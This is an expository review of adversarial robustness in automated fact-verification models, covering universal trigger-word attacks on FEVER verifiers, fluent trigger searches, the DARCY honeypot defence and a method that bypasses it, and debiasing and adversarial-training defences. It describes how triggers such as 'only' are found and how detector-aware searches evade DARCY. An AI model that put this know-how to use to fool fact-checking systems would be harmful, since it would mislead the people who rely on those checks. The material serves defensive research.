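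The first effect can be large. In the invented case, suppose the verifier misclassifies 200 of the 600 correctly labelled claims. A filter with unrelated weaknesses would pass 90% of these 200 and 90% of the other 400, so the verifier's error rate on the correctly labelled claims that remain would still be 33%. A filter with the same weakness as the verifier might pass 380 of the 400 but only 80 of the 200. The measured error rate would then be 17%, about half the true rate.

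Atanasova and colleagues filtered their generated claims with an NLI model trained on SNLI, but the intended labels matched the human ones with a macro F1 of only 0.589 overall. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that the word "nobody" makes a model trained on SNLI fail on nearly every entailment example, so this kind of filter is vulnerable to trigger words too. No one has measured how much of the mismatch this vulnerability caused. Training the filter on other data would help only if those data lack the same give-away words. A simple test would be to run the filter on the claims without evidence. If it still picks the intended label much more often than chance, it is relying partly on the claims' wording.

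The problem is milder when software chooses which labels people check. Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification datasets. Four language models judged every example, and annotators then checked only those where at least one model disagreed with the existing label and three automatic judges approved of its reasoning. Of these 344 examples, the annotators found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the whole set. Both figures are minimums, because nobody checked examples where all four models agreed with a wrong label.

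Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second to fifth of nine. Every model's macro F1 also rose, with OpenAI's o1 going from 0.727 to 0.854. Some of that rise probably comes from the method, because every corrected label moved towards a verdict that a language model had given. The four models that helped find the errors were not in the ranking, but similar models may make similar mistakes.

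The invented case shows the size of this bias. Suppose people check only the 236 claims on which the less perfect verifier seems to be wrong, and correct the 128 labels they find to be at fault. The verifier's score rises from 66% to 85%, which is higher than its true accuracy of 80% because nobody has checked the 32 claims where the verifier and the label are both wrong. The new score is still much closer to the true accuracy than the original was, and getting it takes about a third of the work of checking every claim.

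The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. The examples were the hardest cases, and a second round resolved some of the disagreements. But many examples have no single right label for a filter to preserve, and leaving them out of a test is probably best.

### Scoring attacks by their correct claims

Researchers can also keep the bad claims in the test and lower the attack's score to account for them. Thorne and colleagues' potency score multiplies the damage an attack causes by the share of its claims that are correct. They applied it to three kinds of attack, one of them in three versions.

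| Attack | Damage before weighting | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| SEARs, rules from all FEVER development claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs, rules from 1,000 of those claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| SEARs, rules from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Dictionary substitution and translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| No attack | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

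Semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs) are replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", that software finds by looking for paraphrases that change a model's answer. On FEVER, only 50% to 62.5% of the resulting claims were correct, although Liu and colleagues describe the method in their survey as preserving meaning. Many rules replaced "a" with "the", which made some claims nonsensical. Others deleted "only", which can change the correct label just as adding it can.

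The hand-written rules also failed on some claims. One rule turned "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X", which works for most claims, but it turned "*Chinatown*'s producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called *Chinatown*'s producer".

Thorne and colleagues also give each system a resilience score, its average score over all the attacks, in which attacks with more correct claims count for more:

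resilience(*s*) = Σ *c*ₐ × *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *c*ₐ

Here *c*ₐ is the share of attack *a*'s claims that are correct, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the score of system *s* on that attack's claims, and the sums run over all attacks.

The most resilient system, at 58.7%, had come fourth on ordinary FEVER claims. Part of its advantage came from answering NOT ENOUGH INFO when it couldn't find evidence. This verdict needs no evidence to count as correct, so high resilience doesn't always mean that a system understood the claims.

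Potency can mislead too, because it multiplies two averages, which works only if the systems err equally often on correct and incorrect claims. In the invented case, a perfect verifier scores 77% against the old labels, so the apparent damage is 23%. Multiplying that by the 77% of claims that are correct gives a potency of 18%, although the verifier made no mistakes. Scoring the systems only on claims that a person has confirmed would avoid this, but then somebody has to check every claim in the test, not just a sample of about 100.

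### How FEVER 2.0 checked its claims

The organisers of the FEVER 2.0 competition did check every claim, annotating each for grammar, label and compliance with FEVER's guidelines. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which some teams built fact-checking systems, others wrote claims to break them, and a third group could repair the systems. Each attacking team could submit up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers for each label.

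| Attack | Correct claims | Potency | Damage before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 66.8% | 78.8% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 51.5% | 79.6% |
| Organisers' rules | 82.3% | 49.7% | 60.3% |

The last column is potency divided by the share of correct claims. NbAuzDrLqg would have narrowly won on potency alone, but it came third because more than a third of its claims were faulty. The team wrote most of its claims by hand, so human authorship didn't guarantee correct labels. TMLab generated many of its claims with a version of GPT-2, but people labelled them and added the evidence.

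Thorne and colleagues counted only correct claims in their breakdown by type of attack, which avoids the problem with multiplied averages. The choice of score also matters. Every system scored zero on nine paraphrased claims from TMLab under FEVER's rule, which requires both the right verdict and the right evidence. The systems gave the right verdict 43% of the time on average but failed to find the evidence, so the zero doesn't show that wording misled a verifier. None of the attacks used trigger words found by a search, so the competition is useful here mainly as a model of how to check claims.

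### Can a fluency check catch a trigger?

A detector in a live system has to work from the incoming claim alone, because the original isn't available for comparison. An obvious sign to look for is ungrammatical wording, as in "None Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt", which perplexity should pick up.

Atanasova and colleagues' triggers raised average perplexity only from 11.92 to 12.96, with standard deviations of about 46 and 55. If perplexity followed a bell curve with those figures, a threshold that flagged 5% of claims without triggers would flag only about 9% of those with them. The real distribution is far from a bell curve, but the two groups clearly overlap a great deal. For refuted claims, average perplexity fell from 12.14 without a trigger to 11.91 with one meant to produce SUPPORTS, so a filter would have scored the attacked claims as slightly more natural.

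A better-designed check might catch more triggered claims. The measurements came from RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. A model that predicts each word only from the words before it might assign "None Philip" a lower probability. A detector could also delete each word in turn and look for one whose removal makes the claim much more natural. This would compare each claim with a shortened version of itself, so the large differences between claims would matter less. It should catch "investors" more easily than "only", which is an ordinary way to begin a sentence.

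Attackers can also search for fluent triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this with three-word triggers for film reviews. They searched only common sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalised phrases with high perplexity under GPT-2, meaning phrases the model rates as improbable. The penalty is light, because a fall of 20,000 in perplexity counts only as much as one unit of the classifier's loss.

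The fluent phrases were about as damaging as the clumsy ones. "Irredeemably disgusting garbage" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for "sucks lifeless lifeless", which the ordinary search had found. On negative reviews, "wondrously radiant vitality" and a similar phrase reduced accuracy from 0.89 to 0.12, a slightly smaller drop than the ordinary trigger caused.

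These results are limited evidence about fact-checking. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test whether fluent triggers escape a detector. The search also scores only the fluency of the phrase itself, so the phrase may still fit awkwardly with the review. A positive review arguably stops being positive once it opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the same objection applies to "none". A single word such as "some" or "only" is already fluent, so an attacker targeting FEVER has little need for this method.

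### Setting traps for the attacker

Le and colleagues based DARCY, their defence against universal triggers, on the honeypot, an idea from computer security. The defender deliberately plants weaknesses in the model so that an attacker's search will find those first.

1. For each label, the defender chooses some trapdoor words, such as "queen gambit" for the label "positive".
2. The defender adds these words to copies of negative reviews, labels the copies positive, and trains the classifier on them along with the normal data. The classifier now has a strong tendency to call any text with "queen gambit" positive.
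3. The defender trains a second network to recognise the pattern that such texts produce in the classifier's last layer. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough, because a search may end on a word that is merely close to a trapdoor.

An attacker looking for words that make the model classify negative reviews as positive should then end up at or near a trapdoor, and the second network flags the attack. Le and colleagues tested this against increasingly knowledgeable attackers.

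| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the ordinary search | Up to 99% of attacks caught, with under 2% false alarms in most cases |
| Skips the 20 best candidate words | 85% to 100% caught with five trapdoors per label, with 0.1% to 9.3% false alarms |
| Knows about the trapdoors and builds a copy of the detector | Almost none caught with one trapdoor per label, over 98% with ten or more |
| Has the detector itself | Detection falls sharply, however many trapdoors there are |

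The second row covers a recurrent neural network and BERT on four datasets. On BERT, a simpler defence did nearly as well, catching 83% to 95% of attacks. The defender attacks their own model several times and trains a detector on the triggers they find. A similarity-based detector, which compares each text with a copy missing its first few words, was close to useless on BERT. It caught 64% to 74% of attacks but also flagged about half of the unattacked texts.

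Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 incoming claims contain a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of attacks with 2% false alarms will find nearly all 10 and also flag about 200 honest claims. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged claims, but not if the system rejects them automatically.

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, later found triggers that mostly avoid DARCY's traps. Their search keeps only candidates that the detector classifies as ordinary text, then picks those that most damage the classifier. DARCY's detection rate fell by at least 41 percentage points on recurrent networks and at least 91 on convolutional ones. On one film-review dataset with BERT, the detector flagged every text, with or without a trigger. They call the attack black-box, but the published procedure runs examples through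 the detector, so the result mostly confirms the weakness in the last row of the table.

Le and colleagues did not test DARCY on claim verification. Their four datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews, whether a sentence is subjective, and the topic of news stories. They also ran a case study on a fake-news detector. A three-word trigger cut the detector's accuracy to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones, and DARCY caught up to 99% of the attacks. But that detector takes only the article as input, without evidence to compare it with.

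Using the method in a verifier would raise a problem that those tasks don't have. The trapdoors teach the model to give a verdict because of a word, regardless of the evidence, which a verifier should never do. An ordinary claim that happened to contain a trapdoor word would get a wrong verdict, a false alarm or both. Choosing rare words as trapdoors would reduce this risk.

The traps also catch only attackers who search on the defended model or a close copy of it. Someone who counts words in FEVER's public training data, or searches on their own verifier, would find the trigger word "only" without encountering a trapdoor. Le and colleagues tested a related case in which the attacker first copies the defended model by querying it. The traps partly carried over to the copy on three datasets but not on the fourth.

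## Can data augmentation and reweighting break the link between words and labels?

Data augmentation and reweighting can weaken the link, though neither removes it. An ordinary BERT verifier trained on FEVER gets about 59% of the generated symmetric pairs right, and the methods tested on it typically add 3 to 10 points, most with little loss of accuracy on ordinary claims. It is largely unknown whether they also protect a verifier against trigger words, because researchers tested them mainly on biased wording. The exception is VitaminC, a training set that doubled one verifier's accuracy on claims containing known triggers.

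In their September 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found a matching defence for only 13 of 53 known attacks on fact-checking systems. Those 13 include ten of the 38 attacks that work through the claim, but not the trigger-word attack. Eight of the listed defences address the same problem, symmetric pairs, in which one piece of evidence supports each claim and another refutes it. The survey lists VitaminC only as a dataset, so its count leaves out the one test on triggers.

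### Giving the exceptions more weight

In an invented training set with two labels, 83 of the 100 claims containing "did not" are refuted and 17 are supported. A verifier that always answers REFUTES for claims with this phrase is wrong on only 17 of them, so training does little to correct the shortcut. Schuster and colleagues proposed giving the exceptions more weight. If each of the 17 supported claims gets an extra weight of 3.88, it counts as 4.88 claims. Together they count as about 83 (17 × 4.88), the same as the refuted claims, so the phrase no longer favours either label.

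Real claims contain many phrases, and a weight that balances one may unbalance another. The method therefore chooses all the weights together. If claim *i* has extra weight αᵢ, the bias of phrase *j* towards label *c* is its weighted share of that label:

*b*(*j*, *c*) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over claims with phrase *j* and label *c* ÷ Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all claims with phrase *j*

The weights, none of them negative, are those that minimise

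Σⱼ max over *c* of *b*(*j*, *c*) + λ‖α‖₂

The first part is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels. The second part is a constant λ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then multiplies the loss on each example by 1 + αᵢ. Since the weights depend only on the data, the method works with any verifier.

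On FEVER's training data, the weighting nearly removed the link between the REFUTES label and the ten phrases most typical of refuted claims. The weighted share of "did not" claims labelled REFUTES fell from 83% to 35%, close to the third expected from an even spread over three labels. For the other nine phrases, the share ended up between 30% and 35%.

The verifiers improved much less than the data. BERT's accuracy rose 3.3 points to 61.6% on the generated symmetric pairs but fell 1.6 points to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER claims. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on the ordinary claims.

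One likely reason is that the weights balance each phrase separately, while BERT can learn from combinations of words. Reweighting also can't balance a phrase that occurs with only one label, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. And it makes labelling mistakes more harmful. If one of the 17 supported claims in the invented example is really refuted, the mistake now counts almost five times.

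### Learning less from the easy examples

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a claim-only model instead of phrase counts. If this model can predict an example's label without the evidence, that example should have less influence on the verifier's training. They tried two ways of reducing this influence.

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the claim-only model gives label *k* the probability *b*ₖ and the verifier gives it *m*ₖ, the combined probability is

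*p*ₖ = *b*ₖ*m*ₖ ÷ Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*m*ⱼ

The verifier learns from the loss on this combined prediction. Suppose there are two labels and the claim contains "did not". The claim-only model gives REFUTES a probability of 0.9, and the verifier, which also takes the evidence as input, gives it 0.6. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.54 for REFUTES and 0.04 for SUPPORTS, which rescale to 0.93 and 0.07.

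The push that training gives to the verifier's score for the correct label is 1 minus the probability assigned to that label.

| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| REFUTES | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.93 = 0.07 |
| SUPPORTS | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 |

The verifier learns very little from an example when the phrase points to the right label, and more than usual when it points to the wrong one. If the claim-only model assigns every label the same probability, the product leaves the verifier's probabilities unchanged and training proceeds as normal. The claim-only model is needed only during training.

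Debiased focal loss uses the claim-only model to set the weight of each example directly:

loss = −(1 − *b*)^γ × ln *m*

Here *b* and *m* are the probabilities that the claim-only model and the verifier give to the correct label. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set it to 2. In the same example, the claim then has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, if it is refuted and 0.9², or 0.81, if it is supported, so the exception counts 81 times as much.

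With BERT, product of experts raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 56.5% to 66.3%, while accuracy on FEVER barely changed, from 86.0% to 86.5%. Debiased focal loss raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs to 64.0% but lowered accuracy on FEVER to 83.1%.

These gains depend heavily on the claim-only model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, repeated product of experts with a small claim-only network and gained only 1.6 points on the symmetric pairs, while accuracy fell slightly on a later release of the pairs. They then used BERT as the claim-only model, trained it on claims whose wording gave away the label, and added a second model that was given only the evidence. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 69.1%. A claim-only model that is too weak misses part of the shortcut, but one that is too strong may also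 pick up legitimate information and so weaken the verifier's training on it.

### Subtracting what the claim alone suggests

CLEVER, introduced in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), corrects a verifier's verdicts without changing how the verifier is trained. It trains an ordinary verifier and a claim-only model separately, then runs both on each claim and subtracts the claim-only model's output from the verifier's.

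In one example, the claim and the evidence each list the US states that allow the electric chair, but one list has Idaho where the other has Virginia, so the correct label is REFUTES.

| | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with claim and evidence | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Claim-only model | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.09 | 0.09 |

The verifier wrongly predicts SUPPORTS, but its confidence in that label is slightly lower with the evidence than with the claim alone. The subtraction isolates this difference and changes the verdict to REFUTES.

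With two labels, the subtraction picks whichever label the evidence made more likely, however small the change. If the claim-only model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.98 and the verifier gives it 0.97 after reading evidence that plainly supports the claim, the subtraction wrongly returns REFUTES. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting can also discard useful information when a claim's wording isn't biased.

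CLEVER's results look better than those of any other method here. Accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose from 72.1% to 84.7%, a gain of 12.7 points. The paper's figure of 17.55% is the relative increase. On adversarial claims from earlier FEVER research, accuracy rose by 6.4 points, or 10.35% in relative terms. Liu and colleagues report this gain as about 10 points.

Two of the tests favour the method, however. One of them, called Hard, consists of the 3,317 claims in FEVER's development set that a claim-only model gets wrong. CLEVER raised accuracy on these from 78.1% to 90.2%. But if the claim-only model is wrong about a claim, subtracting its output can only push the verdict towards the correct label. On the other 13,347 claims, where the claim-only model is right, subtracting can only push the verdict away from it. Those claims make up 80% of the set, and the paper's results table gives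 no accuracy for them or for the set as a whole. (This assumes that the same claim-only model selected the claims and supplied the subtraction, or at least a very similar one.)

The symmetric test has a milder form of the same problem. Xu and colleagues used 717 pairs, the full set without the original FEVER pairs. Each original claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. A system that never read the evidence could score up to 67% by guessing each claim's usual label from the wording and answering the opposite. This flaw may help any method that discourages the usual answer, but it could help CLEVER most, because CLEVER does so directly.

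### Writing the missing counterexamples

Data augmentation adds new exceptions to the data, whereas reweighting can only use those already there. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) starts with a supported claim and its evidence and automatically creates three more claim-evidence pairs. One example is the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days.

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it. "Over 30 days" becomes "less than 10 days".
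2. The software compares the two claims to find the words that changed, looks for the old words in the evidence, and replaces them with the new ones. The evidence now says that filming took less than 10 days.
3. It pairs both claims with both versions of the evidence.

| Claim | Original evidence: over 30 days | Edited evidence: less than 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 days | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
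| Less than 10 days | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

Each claim now appears once with each label, so its wording alone doesn't help predict the label. Suppose a verifier ignores the evidence and always gives the first claim a probability *p* of being supported. Its total training loss on that claim's two pairs is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 the total is 2.41, because the verifier does well on one pair and very badly on the other. The lowest total it can reach without using the evidence is 1.39, at *p* = 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

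The original training data remain, however, so the new pairs dilute the bias without removing it. Suppose the software adds 100 "did not" claims to the invented case of 83 refuted and 17 supported claims, and pairs each new claim with both versions of the evidence. The resulting 100 refuted and 100 supported pairs lower the share labelled REFUTES from 83% to 61%.

The method can also make the bias worse. If more than three words of the claim change, the software leaves the evidence unedited, because editing it would often produce nonsense, but it still keeps the new refuted claim. If this happened to all 100 new claims, the share labelled REFUTES would rise to 92%. Skipped edits are probably fairly common. CrossAug adds 0.58 new pairs for every original one, and by a rough calculation fewer than half of the supported claims can have received all three new pairs.

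Lee and colleagues also tested the two kinds of change separately. An ordinary BERT verifier scored 58.8% on the symmetric pairs. Adding only the rewritten claims raised this to 61.0%, adding only the edited evidence raised it to 67.1%, and the full method reached 68.9%. Most of the benefit comes from showing the verifier the same claim with evidence that leads to a different verdict. Adding data without such contrasts hardly helped. Paraphrased claims raised the score by 0.3 points, and random word swaps and synonyms lowered it by 0.2.

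CrossAug also helped when there was little training data. On the symmetric pairs, a verifier trained with CrossAug on 2,427 examples, 1% of the usual number, beat an ordinary verifier trained on all of FEVER. Product of experts helped little at that size. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the model that rewrites claims for CrossAug was trained on another dataset, in which people had written false versions of true claims.

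Swapping a few words works best when one sentence of evidence decides the claim. Even then, automatic edits can produce wrong labels, for example if the old fact also appears elsewhere in the evidence in different words. Claims that depend on several pieces of evidence are harder, because an edit to one piece may contradict another. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) introduced RACE, a method for such claims that creates examples with a changed label while preserving the logical relationships between the pieces of evidence.

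### One claim and two versions of a sentence

People can write more varied contrasting examples than software can. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) took the examples for its VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are often nearly identical but lead to different verdicts on the same claim.

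In one example, an editor raised the figure for worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million and updated the percentages to match. Annotators wrote a claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units, representing over 65.5% of Toyota's sales. The old sentence supports this claim and the new one refutes it. They also wrote a claim with both comparisons reversed, which the new sentence supports and the old one refutes.

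The team began with about 200 million revisions. A classifier selected the most promising sentences, and annotators reviewed 304,671 of them and found a real change of fact in 107,056. Seventy native English speakers then wrote and reviewed the claims, producing 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from editing FEVER evidence by hand, as was done for the symmetric test set.

A claim-only model trained on the Wikipedia part of VitaminC reached 50% accuracy, the same as always answering SUPPORTS. The part based on FEVER is balanced like the symmetric test set, so a claim-only model can only guess there. Claim-only tests can't measure another shortcut, which is treating words shared by the claim and the evidence as a sign of support. To limit this shortcut, annotators were instructed to avoid copying phrases and figures from the evidence where they could. Supported claims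 still share slightly more wording with their evidence than refuted ones do.

The team tested two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. The table shows the larger model's accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims on which the verifier changed its verdict when given the contrasting evidence, as it should. MNLI is a large natural language inference dataset covering many kinds of text.

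| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial claims | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| VitaminC | 76.0 | 94.8 | 82.5 | 89.6 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 90.9 |

Adding VitaminC to FEVER improved every measure of robustness and lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by only 0.4 points. Accuracy on the symmetric and adversarial claims also kept rising when Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay held the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more FEVER examples with VitaminC ones, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. The gain of 8 to 10 points on the adversarial claims, which came from the FEVER 2.0 competition, is better evidence of a general improvement than the gain on the symmetric claims, because a third of VitaminC was made by the same method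 as the symmetric test.

VitaminC doesn't cover all topics equally. About half of the claims based on real revisions concern numbers, and around 15% are about COVID-19, because Wikipedia editors update those facts most often. A verifier trained only on VitaminC was 76% accurate on FEVER, so the dataset works better as an addition to a verifier's usual training data than as a replacement.

### Comparing the methods

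The table compares the methods on the generated symmetric pairs, with BERT as the verifier. Each row shows accuracy in per cent without and with the method. The figures for reweighting, product of experts and CrossAug come from Lee and colleagues, who ran all three under the same conditions and averaged five runs. Those for debiased focal loss come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and those for CLEVER from Xu and colleagues. VitaminC is missing because its tests used a different verifier and, judging by the percentages, the later release of the pairs.

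| Method | FEVER | Symmetric pairs | Gain on symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 86.2 → 85.6 | 58.8 → 61.9 | 3.1 |
| Debiased focal loss | 86.0 → 83.1 | 56.5 → 64.0 | 7.5 |
| Product of experts | 86.2 → 86.5 | 58.8 → 65.3 | 6.5 |
| CrossAug | 86.2 → 85.3 | 58.8 → 68.9 | 10.1 |
| CLEVER | not given | 72.1 → 84.7 | 12.7 |

Reweighting is clearly the weakest method and does worse than adding contrasting examples. The order of the others is less certain, because the gain from product of experts varied across tests by more than most of the differences between methods. It was 9.8 points in the original paper, 6.5 in the tests by Lee and colleagues, 4.4 in those by Xu and colleagues and 1.6 in the repeat with a small claim-only network. CLEVER and CrossAug can be compared directly only in Xu and colleagues' tests, where CrossAug reached 78.9%, about 6 points below CLEVER.

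Xu and colleagues' verifier started much higher, at 72.1%, although it was also BERT and the pairs appear to be the same. The main difference is that they left the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims out of the training data. The symmetric pairs have only two labels, so a verifier trained on all three is wrong every time it answers NOT ENOUGH INFO. This probably happens often, because Lee and colleagues' ordinary verifier scored only 40.8% on FM2, another dataset with only supported and refuted claims, where random guessing would score about 50%.

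A method could therefore score higher just by making the verifier less likely to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. This might explain an odd result from Zhao and colleagues, whose best version of product of experts also raised accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims from 86.1% to 93.3%. Removing a shortcut that works on those claims should not improve accuracy by 7 points. If their development set contained only supported and refuted claims, as other researchers' did, fewer NOT ENOUGH INFO answers would raise both scores. The results tables give only overall accuracy, so they can't show how often this happened. This matters because a fact-checking system needs to be able to report that the evidence doesn't settle a claim.

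### What it costs on ordinary claims

Most of the methods lower BERT's score on FEVER by less than 2 points. Part of that drop does not reflect worse fact-checking, because the verifier had earned those points by relying on phrases such as "did not".

Debiasing can reduce overall accuracy much more in a weaker model. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied debiased focal loss to InferSent on natural language inference, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on examples whose wording didn't give away the label, but overall accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the same difficult examples and lost only 1.0 overall. Raising γ strengthens the debiasing but lowers overall accuracy further, so whoever trains the verifier must decide how much accuracy to give up. Choosing well requires test data without the bias, which may not exist for a new subject.

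### The bias has to be known beforehand

All of these methods require knowing in advance where the shortcut is. Reweighting covers shortcuts in short phrases, while product of experts, debiased focal loss and CLEVER cover those anywhere in the claim, which is more flexible because nobody has to list the words. None of them will detect a shortcut that depends on how the claim and the evidence relate.

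Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested two debiasing methods on HANS, a test for natural language inference models that assume a sentence must be true if all its words appear in the premise. In an invented example, "The doctor thanked the actor" has the same words as "The actor thanked the doctor", but doesn't follow from it. BERT scored 61.9% on HANS. Using a bias model to train it to ignore give-away words in the hypothesis lowered the score slightly, to 60.4% with product of experts and 60.6% with debiased focal loss. Using a bias model that measured word overlap instead raised the score to 66.3% and 69.3%, respectively. Using both bias models together kept most of the gains on both kinds of test.

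Word overlap may also explain why triggers rarely push a verdict to SUPPORTS. A verifier that no longer relies on "did not" as a cue may still treat matching words as support, and an attacker who can change more than one word could exploit this.

Zhao and colleagues note that it can be very hard to know which shortcuts matter in real applications. They also found that guarding against a shortcut absent from the test data sometimes lowers accuracy, so someone defending a verifier can't simply add a bias model for every shortcut they can think of.

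### Symmetric pairs are not searched triggers

A symmetric test measures a verifier's average performance on phrases that people wrote. An attacker searches about 50,000 words for the one that misleads the verifier most, then inserts it where no writer would. Halving the influence of the most common give-away phrases could therefore raise the average considerably and still leave one rare word that fools the verifier almost every time.

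Results on other adversarial claims also suggest that these are separate weaknesses. In tests by Lee and colleagues, plain paraphrasing barely improved results on the symmetric pairs, but it had the highest score of any method on the FEVER 2.0 claims, at 52.5%, compared with 51.8% for CrossAug and 49.7% with no defence. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CrossAug gained 6.8 points on the symmetric pairs but lost 0.2 points on the adversarial claims.

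The only direct evidence on triggers comes from VitaminC. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested their verifiers on 186 claims written around trigger words from the 2020 attack on FEVER. The table shows the verifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Smaller ALBERT | Larger ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3.3 | 32.8 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 38.7 | 43.5 |
| MNLI | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| VitaminC | 86.7 | 67.2 |
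| VitaminC and FEVER | 72.0 | 65.6 |

The largest contrast, which the paper reports as 3.33% to 86.67%, is also the least reliable, because neither score is possible with 186 claims. For example, six correct answers would be 3.23% and seven would be 3.76%. The scores match 1 and 26 correct answers out of 30, so they may come from a smaller set. The larger model's scores are all possible with 186 claims. It got 61 right after training on FEVER and 125 after training on VitaminC, a difference far too large to be chance.

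It is less clear that the contrasting evidence was responsible. The larger model did best after training on MNLI alone, with 135 correct answers, ten more than after training on VitaminC. MNLI has no such contrasts, and its claims have well-known give-away words of their own, including negations. Training on MNLI alone also gave the lowest scores on the symmetric and adversarial claims. The ten-claim lead could be chance, but if the contrasts were responsible, MNLI should have done worse than VitaminC.

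The explanation may lie in how the verifiers learned to recognise undecided claims. For FEVER's NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, the team sampled neutral sentences from a related article, which are often easy to tell apart from real evidence. MNLI and the Wikipedia part of VitaminC both contain cases that are harder to tell apart. In the original attack, people labelled many of the trigger-based claims NOT ENOUGH INFO, so a verifier that handles this label well would have an advantage whether or not it resists trigger words. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each label, which would show whether this happened.

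The triggers were also old ones, found by searching on a RoBERTa verifier trained on FEVER. Some defences look strong against old triggers only because the defended model is vulnerable to different words. A new search on the VitaminC verifier would show whether it is vulnerable to fewer words or just different ones.

CLEVER should in theory resist some triggers particularly well. If "nothing" pushes both the verifier and the claim-only model towards REFUTES, subtracting the claim-only model's output cancels much of the effect. But an attacker who has both models can search on the difference between their outputs for words that affect the verifier more than the claim-only model. The search is quick, so repeating it on each defended verifier would take little time.

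## Does adversarial training make claim verification robust?

Adversarial training means training a verifier on examples made to fool it, with their correct labels. It works very well against the kinds of change that appear in the training data and much less reliably against others. In a large recent experiment on numbers in claims, it raised accuracy from 8.7% to 97.7% on claims whose label had flipped. But a version trained without masked numbers got only 13.4% of masked-number claims right. Nobody seems to have published a test of adversarial training against trigger words in fact-checking. The closest experiment uses film reviews, and a new trigger still fooled the trained model about half the time.

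### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training claims. The strict form of adversarial training lets an attacker make the worst allowed change to every claim first:

minimise over θ: (1/*N*) × Σ max over δ of loss(θ; δ(*c*ᵢ), *E*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ(δ))

Here δ is a change from a set of allowed changes, such as adding any one word to the front of the claim, and *y*ᵢ(δ) is the correct label after that change. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the trainer minimises a loss that the attacker maximises. In practice, the attacker finds the most damaging changes for the current verifier, the trainer updates the verifier on them, and the process repeats.

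A universal trigger is a weaker opponent than this formula assumes, because one word has to serve for every claim. In an invented example with two claims and three possible words, the verifier has these losses on the correct label:

| Word added | Claim A | Claim B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| only | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| never | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| every | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The most damaging universal trigger is "only", with an average loss of 1.2. An attacker who can pick a different word for each claim raises the average loss to 1.7 by using "only" on claim A and "never" on claim B. The tailored attack always does at least as much damage as any universal trigger from the same list, so a verifier that withstands it also withstands those triggers.

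*DUEL* (2026) applies the two-player version of adversarial training to claims about images. One copy of a model writes a true claim about a picture and then alters it slightly to make it false, while another copy learns to tell the two apart. No person checks the labels, so the method depends on the first copy's altered claims actually being false.

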